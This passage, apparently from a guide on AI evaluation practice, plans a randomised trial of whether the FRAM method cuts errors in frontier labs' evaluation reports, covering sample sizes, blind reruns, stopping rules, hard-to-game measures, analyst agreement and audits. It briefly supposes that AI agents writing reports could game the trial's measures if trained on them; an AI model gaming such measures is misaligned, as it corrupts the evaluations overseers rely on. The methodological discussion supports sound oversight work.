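A smaller lab should estimate the correlation from its past reports before giving up on a trial. If the correlation is 0.01 instead of 0.05, 16 teams per arm with 27 reports each would be enough. Several labs could also pool their teams. With ten teams per arm, 27 reports per team and a correlation of 0.05, a lab could reliably detect only a fall from 20% to below 8%, so it should treat its trial as a pilot.

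A lab could also test a remedy that came out of a FRAM study, such as a warning on any report whose evaluators cut elicitation. It could assign the warning to individual reports at random, which would mostly remove the problem of resemblance within teams. This would not test whether FRAM itself helps.

No lab could run such a trial with disasters as the outcome. If one release in 1,000 led to a disaster and FRAM halved that risk, each arm would need about 47,000 releases. A lab that makes 50 releases a year would take almost 1,900 years to finish. A record without disasters in the meantime would prove little, as the zero-failure bound shows. A lab can therefore test whether FRAM reduces common errors, but it has to argue separately that fewer such errors make a disaster less likely.

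### Scoring blind and knowing when to stop

Someone outside both groups should rerun each evaluation without knowing which method the team used or what score it reported. If the two scores disagree, a reviewer who also doesn't know the method or which score is the team's decides which is right and whether the correction is material. With 1,512 reports, the lab would have to automate most of the reruns.

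Reruns will miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, true rates of 20% and 12% will look like 16% and 9.6%, and the basic number of reports needed per arm rises from 326 to 424. The lab can plant a few known errors in practice reports beforehand to estimate what share the reruns catch.

The lab also decides in advance when the trial will end, for example once every team has written 27 reports. If managers check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the difference is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The lab should stop early only if one method seems to be doing harm, for example if FRAM teams overlook warnings that the other teams catch.

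### Measures that are hard to game

The lab should judge the trial by the error rate, but it can use other measures to check whether an improvement made something else worse. The best of these measures come from records that the teams under study do not control.

| Measure | Why it is hard to game | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by an independent rerun | The team doesn't know what the rerun will find | The rerun may use the same faulty test or grading model, or teams may switch to easier evaluations |
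| Time from warning to action | The software records both times | Staff may respond quickly with a trivial action, or raise fewer warnings |
| Age of exceptions to policy | The permission system records when each exception began | Staff may close an old exception and open an identical one, or write it into the policy |

The time to action is especially easy to miscalculate. Suppose a team acted on four of its ten warnings within an hour, and the other six have been open for a month. The average for completed warnings is under an hour, but the median for all ten is more than a month. The lab should include open warnings in the calculation and report how many there were.

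The lab should also record how many evaluations each team completes and how difficult they are, since a team can make fewer errors by doing less or easier work. If AI agents write some of the reports, the lab should keep all of these measures out of the agents' training.

### Two teams model one process

The trial would show whether teams that use FRAM make fewer errors, but not whether the models they draw are any good. To test the models, the lab can have two teams study the same process separately and predict what will happen.

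The nuclear industry has done this with methods for estimating how often operators will make mistakes. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), nine teams of analysts predicted how four control-room crews would handle simulated accidents. At least two teams used each method, so the researchers could distinguish a weakness in a method from differences between the analysts using it. The assessors summarised the predictions before they learned how the crews had performed.

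The teams disagreed significantly about the chance of each error. Two teams using the same method sometimes produced similar numbers for different reasons. Some teams also formed different impressions from their interviews with the plant's trainers.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports similar trouble with three methods that, like FRAM, look at a whole system. Analysts used the methods to study a fatal collision between an Uber automated vehicle and a pedestrian. The median agreement between analysts ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 on the Matthews coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement. AcciMap, one of the three, arranges the causes of an accident by level and links them. With this method, one analyst's choices typically matched 57% of another's when they placed causes on levels, but only 27% when they drew links. The study did not include FRAM, but a FRAM model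 also consists largely of links.

For its own test, a lab could write 40 yes-or-no questions about the next three months, such as whether reports finished the day before a release meeting will contain more errors than others. Two teams answer them after building separate FRAM models. Two more teams get the same documents, interview notes and hours but only discuss the work. Other staff, who have not seen the answers, collect the results. In this invented outcome, the true answer is "yes" to 16 questions and "no" to 24:

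| Team | Correct "yes" answers | Correct "no" answers | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAM, team A | 12 of 16 | 16 of 24 | 70% | 0.41 |
| FRAM, team B | 8 of 16 | 14 of 24 | 55% | 0.08 |
| Discussion, team C | 11 of 16 | 18 of 24 | 73% | 0.43 |
| Discussion, team D | 10 of 16 | 17 of 24 | 68% | 0.33 |

If the lab had tested only team A, it might have concluded that FRAM predicts well. Team B used the same method and did barely better than chance. It would have scored higher (60%) by answering "no" to every question, and a similarly simple rule also beat Grabbe and colleagues' driving model. The two discussion teams, which didn't draw a model, did about as well as team A. With only 40 questions, luck could explain differences of this size, so the lab should repeat the test on two or three other processes.

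The lab could also combine the teams' answers. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individual analysts did poorly with another risk assessment method but their pooled results were much better. Some of the apparent false alarms also turned out to be credible risks. However, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* cautions that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings. For a fair comparison, the lab would need to pool the discussion teams' answers too.

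### What an outside auditor should see

A lab that has invested in FRAM may be tempted to report only the results that favour it. An outside auditor can guard against this if the lab hands over its trial plan before the first report. The plan would include the outcome, the predictions, the trial size and the stopping rule. Carlucci and colleagues suggest a national AI safety institute or a contracted third party for such a role.

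After the trial, the auditor should see how the lab assigned the teams, the results for every team (including any that dropped out), and all departures from the plan. The auditor should also pick some reports at random and have someone rerun those evaluations, because a lab that picked the reports itself could control which errors were found.

The lab can publish the plan, the number of teams and reports, the error rate in each arm with its margin of uncertainty, and what it decided to do, since none of these would help an attacker much. The public does not need the test questions, staff names, details of unreleased models or the list of current exceptions to the sandbox rules.

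### When to drop the method

The lab should write down what would make it drop FRAM before it has any results. For the main trial, it can use the 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With 28 teams per arm, 27 reports per team and a correlation of 0.05, three possible results would look like this:

| Faulty reports with debriefing and with FRAM | 95% interval for the reduction | Decision |
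|---|---|---|
| 20% and 12% | 2 to 14 percentage points | Keep FRAM |
| 20% and 16% | −2 to 10 points | Use debriefing unless a larger trial favours FRAM |
| 20% and 20% | −6 to 6 points | Drop FRAM |

In the last case, the whole interval lies below 8 points, the smallest improvement the lab had decided was worthwhile. The middle case is inconclusive, and the lab should choose debriefing because it needs no specialist training.

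Three other results should count against FRAM. The lab should drop it if FRAM teams take clearly longer to act on warnings, even if their reports improve. It should stop using FRAM models to predict risks if separate teams keep making different predictions, or if discussion alone predicts as well. If FRAM takes twice the planned hours, the lab should either repeat the trial with debriefing that takes as many hours or drop FRAM. Staff enthusiasm for the diagrams should not override any of these results.
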